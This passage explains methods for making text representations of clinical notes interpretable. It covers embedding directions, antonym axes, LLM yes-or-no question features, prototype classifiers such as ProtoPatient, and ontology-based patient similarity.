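Developers can also keep the embedding and look for meaningful directions in it. *Disentangling Low-Dimensional Vector Space Representations of Text Documents* (Ager, 2021) builds on a method by Derrac and Schockaert, which works as follows for film reviews.

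1. Choose a word, such as *scary*, and train a linear classifier to separate the vectors of documents that contain it from those of documents that don't. The boundary between them is a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is just a line.
2. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, and multiply it by each document's vector. The products rank the documents from least to most scary.
3. Repeat this for many words and keep those whose classifiers separate the documents best.

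Ager also grouped similar directions and used them in small decision trees. A tree that recognised sports films began with an easily understood feature labelled "coach, sports, team, sport, football". Another branch used *virus*, probably because of a single film, and readable features make such accidents easier to notice.

Ager applied the method to doc2vec vectors, among others, so it could suit classifiers like the ones in Utrecht. But a note that says "not agitated" contains the word *agitated*, so the training labels would group it with notes about agitated patients. The resulting direction would measure how much a note discusses agitation. To get a direction for the patient's state, clinicians could label a sample of notes by whether they describe a calm or an agitated patient, and the program could find a direction that separates the two groups.

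For word vectors, a pair of antonyms can define the direction without any labelled notes. This is the idea behind POLAR, which Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues introduced in 2020. To build one axis from *calm* to *agitated*, subtract one vector from the other and find the midpoint:

$$a=v_{agitated}-v_{calm},\qquad m=\frac{v_{agitated}+v_{calm}}{2}$$

The position of any other vector $x$ on the axis is then

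$$s(x)=\frac{2\,(x-m)\cdot a}{a\cdot a}$$

On this scale, *calm* is at −1 and *agitated* is at 1. The earlier example used the invented vectors (0.99, 0.14) for *agitated* and (0.99, −0.14) for *calm*, so the axis is (0, 0.28) and the midpoint is (0.99, 0). The table adds three more words, also with invented vectors.

| Word | Vector | Position on the axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *agitated* | (0.99, 0.14) | 1 |
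| *restless* | (0.97, 0.10) | 0.71 |
| *sleepless* | (0.60, 0.03) | 0.21 |
| *invoice* | (0.05, 0) | 0 |
| *calm* | (0.99, −0.14) | −1 |

The cosine between *calm* and *agitated* is 0.96, but they are at opposite ends of the axis, and the synonym *restless* is near the *agitated* end. A word near 0 could describe a state between calm and agitated, or it could be a word like *invoice* that is unrelated to both. *Sleepless* leans toward *agitated* because agitated patients often sleep badly, and real embeddings could easily show the same effect. An axis built from antonyms therefore doesn't fully separate a symptom from others that occur with it.

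The axis can also explain a linear classifier, because the dot product of the classifier's weights and $a$ is the change in score when *agitated* replaces *calm*. For the contrast classifier in the earlier example, a clinician could read "moving from calm to agitated raises the score by 2.8".

POLAR uses many antonym pairs at once. Their axes usually overlap, so POLAR finds the amounts of each axis that add up to the word's vector. Suppose two axes are (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a word's vector is (0.6, 1.8). The amounts are 1 of each, since (0, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 1.8). Taking the dot product of the word's vector with each axis would instead give 1.8 both times, because it counts their overlap twice. With fewer axes than the embedding has dimensions, the sum can only approximate the word's vector, and the classifier loses any information the axes can't represent.

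Reading an axis from an existing embedding doesn't change the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. But an axis can't recover a distinction that the vectors don't contain. The difference between two word vectors can also reflect something incidental, such as the use of *calm* as a verb. Averaging the differences from several word pairs, including *restless* and *settled*, would reduce this problem.

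Ager found a trade-off between representing similarity and representing features as directions. Ager then adjusted the vectors so that each direction ranked documents by their PMI with the relevant words. This improved the rankings in most cases, and classifiers that used the features also improved. For clinical notes, the rankings would still measure topic, because PMI ignores negation.

Researchers now look for similar features inside large language models. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) describes features that respond to discharge notes from one broad category of diagnoses, such as diseases of the circulation. Of the ten best features for a category, fewer than one on average responded to notes from the neighbouring category. Only two or three responded to the name of a diagnosis on its own, so the features seem to depend on more than disease names. These results are good evidence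 that the features can distinguish heart disease from lung disease, but they don't show whether the features can distinguish a diagnosis that a doctor made from one that a doctor ruled out.

### Answers to questions

A language model can answer questions about a note, and the answers can replace the embedding as the classifier's input. If every question is yes-or-no, the note becomes a list of ones and zeros, and anyone can look up what each one means. The table shows four invented notes and the answers a careful reader would give.

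| Note | Was the patient agitated? | Was the patient calm? | Did the patient sleep badly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Patient agitated overnight, slept badly" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Patient restless overnight, slept badly" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Patient calm overnight, slept badly" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "No agitation overnight, slept well" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The notes with synonyms get identical lists of answers. The notes with antonyms differ in two of the three answers, which lowers their cosine from 0.8 with word counts to 0.5. Poor sleep has its own column, so the classifier can't confuse it with agitation. How well real features work depends on including the right questions and on the language model answering them correctly.

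Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, used language models' answers to yes-or-no questions to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. For one listener, the answers to 29 questions predicted it slightly better than 985 features based on word co-occurrence. They also tested how accurately language models answered such questions on 54 datasets. The models were fairly accurate on average, but close to chance on whether a text was about mathematics research. The texts that should have received a "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models usually answered yes. This is another confusion between related things, this time in the model's answers. Newer models probably do better, but a hospital should check their answers on its own notes.

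A short list of questions is cheap to answer, but thousands of questions about millions of texts are not. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, estimated that GPT-4o-mini would cost $244,551 to answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million short texts. At that price, which is less than $3 per million answers, 50 questions about each of the 4,280 admission periods in Utrecht would cost about 60 cents. The Utrecht texts are much longer, but even at 20 times the price, they would cost about $12. Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost, and several of the clinical studies ran their models locally.

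Sun and colleagues cut the estimated cost to $41 by training small networks to predict the language model's answers from an ordinary text embedding. The predictions matched the language model's answers 96% of the time. However, the questions are designed to get a "no" for most texts, so this figure is little evidence of how well the networks predict the rarer "yes" answers.

This shortcut also brings back the original problem. If the embedding places "slept well" close to "slept badly", a network given only the embedding may not reliably determine whether the patient slept badly. The clinician would see a clear question and answer, with no sign that the underlying vector barely distinguishes the two. The method also removes questions as duplicates if their embeddings are too similar, so it could delete "Is the patient calm?" because the list already includes "Is the patient agitated?"

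The accuracy of these general-purpose embeddings depends on the task. Their similarity scores for pairs of sentences had an average correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.86 for the best ordinary embedding. In search, they scored 30 out of 100, compared with 62 for the best ordinary embedding and 48 for a standard keyword method.

They are also less readable than they sound. Explaining why two sentences count as similar means listing the questions whose answer is "yes" for both, an average of 449 questions. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) shorten the list without changing the accuracy by arranging the questions in four levels, from 213 general ones to 13,914 specific ones. The program computes similarity with specific questions but shows the reader the more general questions above them. For example, a question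 about a genus of flies becomes a question about insects.

In clinical use, the same merging step could remove the information that matters. "Is the patient agitated?" and "Is the patient calm?" might both become "Does the note describe the patient's behaviour?", which identifies only the topic. A clinical version would need to keep some questions separate.

### Questions about clinical notes

Clinical studies have used far fewer questions, and more specific ones. A radiologist on McInerney and colleagues' team wrote the questions for chest X-ray reports, such as whether the patient had a normal cardiac silhouette (the outline of the heart). A language model's answers provided 105 features for a linear classifier, which assigned 12 labels such as "fracture" and "pneumonia". For five of the labels, the highest-weighted feature was one the radiologist had judged relevant in advance.

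The classifier did worse than both a fine-tuned version of BERT and a classifier that used 30,000 word features. The comparison favours those two, because the labels often appeared word for word in the reports. The language model's probability of "yes" worked better as a feature than a plain yes or no, and switching to plain answers lowered the AUC by 0.06 on the X-ray reports. A probability is slightly harder to read, but it lets the classifier give less weight to uncertain answers.

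In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) had language models choose the questions. For each of 1,000 intensive-care admission notes, a model proposed 20 questions that might help predict whether the patient would die. The researchers merged duplicates, kept the 50 questions with the highest total importance, and had the model answer them for every patient. A smaller language model then predicted death from the answers alone. The table gives the best AUC for each family of models.

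| Models | Answers to 50 questions | Full notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| Qwen | 0.869 | 0.882 |

The loss in performance is small. Even ten questions gave an AUC of 0.849 with one LLaMA model, although a Qwen model needed 20 to reach the same level. The developers can read all the questions and remove any that shouldn't influence the prediction, such as one about the patient's occupation.

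However, most of the questions are open-ended, such as "what is the patient's current mental status?", and the answers are free text. The final model is itself a language model, so, as K and colleagues acknowledge, a clinician can see which answers it received but not how each one affected the prediction. 40% to 50% of the answers were "N/A", because the question didn't apply or the note didn't contain the information. The model could learn from which answers were missing, much as the Utrecht forests used the length of the notes.

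*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses logistic regression to keep the final step readable. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes yes-or-no features and judges whether each one applies to each text. The program then revises the features over several rounds, based on the classifier's performance and each feature's importance. This would give a clinician one weight per feature, but a feature can improve prediction without separating agitation from talk about agitation, so clinicians would still have to check the wording.

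Readable models can also benefit from using more of the text than a list of its words. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), the task was to recognise which of 55 medical calculators was needed for each note. A method that could use numbers and phrases from the raw notes did better than one that was given only which words occurred, at least with 220 or about 880 training notes.

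Some findings need a scale instead of a yes or no. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) had language models rate psychiatric symptoms from interview transcripts, and the ratings were almost as reliable as human raters'. The models' ratings were better for symptoms that patients reported than for those an interviewer had to observe. Agitation is mostly something staff observe, so a model that uses nursing notes depends on how well the nurse described it.

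### Similar patients

A prototype classifier compares a patient with a typical case of each diagnosis, so it can justify a prediction by pointing to an earlier patient and the matching passages. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) presents one called ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from admission notes.

For each diagnosis $c$, the classifier learns an attention vector that gives each word $j$ in the note of patient $p$ a share $s_{pcj}$. It uses these shares to average the words' contextual vectors $g_{pj}$, and then measures the distance to a learned prototype $u_c$:

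$$v_{pc}=\sum_j s_{pcj}\,g_{pj},\qquad \hat y_{pc}=\sigma\big(-\lVert v_{pc}-u_c\rVert\big)$$

A smaller distance gives a higher score. The classifier highlights the words with the largest shares, so it can highlight one part of a note for pneumonia and another for sepsis. Because a distance can't be negative, the score from this formula never exceeds 0.5. This makes it better for ranking patients than for telling a doctor the probability of a disease.

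ProtoPatient predicted diagnoses more accurately than PubMedBERT, a biomedical version of BERT. On intensive-care notes with 1,266 possible diagnoses, its AUC averaged over the diagnoses was 0.869, compared with 0.835 for PubMedBERT. Giving PubMedBERT the same kind of attention and the same vector size raised its AUC to 0.847, so the prototypes themselves seem to help. ProtoPatient's advantage was largest for rare diagnoses. A prototype classifier without separate attention for each diagnosis reached only 0.819.

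The classifier compares the patient with the prototype $u_c$, a list of numbers that doesn't belong to any real person. The display instead shows the training patient closest to the prototype. If that patient is still some distance from the prototype, the details a doctor notices may have played no part in the prediction. Showing the distance, as van Aken and colleagues suggest, would help.

Two doctors examined ProtoPatient's output for 20 patients. They judged 21 of 23 prototypical patients to show typical signs of the diagnosis, and found 17 of them helpful for making a decision. They rated the highlighted words as mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correct predictions, but they gave the same rating for 50 of 71 false alarms, so highlights that look relevant are weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

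In a separate test on three diagnoses, ProtoPatient's performance fell faster when the researchers hid its highlighted words than PubMedBERT's did when they hid the words chosen by LIME and three other methods. This suggests that ProtoPatient's highlights are faithful, but the two classifiers may react differently to missing words.

In one published example, the classifier matches "patient was confused" with "patient was disoriented", so it can apparently recognise synonyms. Training should also separate symptoms that point to different diagnoses. It is less likely to separate symptoms that usually occur together in the same disease, because either one is evidence for that disease. Van Aken and colleagues didn't test antonyms or negation. A hospital could test antonyms by changing "confused" to "alert" in a patient's note and checking whether the note's distance from the prototype increases.

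A program can also find similar patients by using an ontology instead of learned vectors. *Explaining Artificial Intelligence Predictions of Disease Progression with Semantic Similarity* (Nunes, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) describes patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles) by codes from medical ontologies. Two codes count as similar if they share a specific parent category. The paper's program computes separate scores for symptoms, other diseases, lifestyle and medication, so a doctor can see in which ways two patients are alike. It also shows the most similar patients who had a different outcome, which could stop a doctor from relying too much on one resemblance.

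This makes the similarity easy to understand but explains little about the classifier. The program calculates similarity separately from the classifier, so it could present the same patients to explain a different model that made the same prediction. As with MeSH, a shared category can also contain opposites. Nunes and colleagues demonstrated the method only on simulated patients, and they say that tests with medical experts are needed to determine its value.
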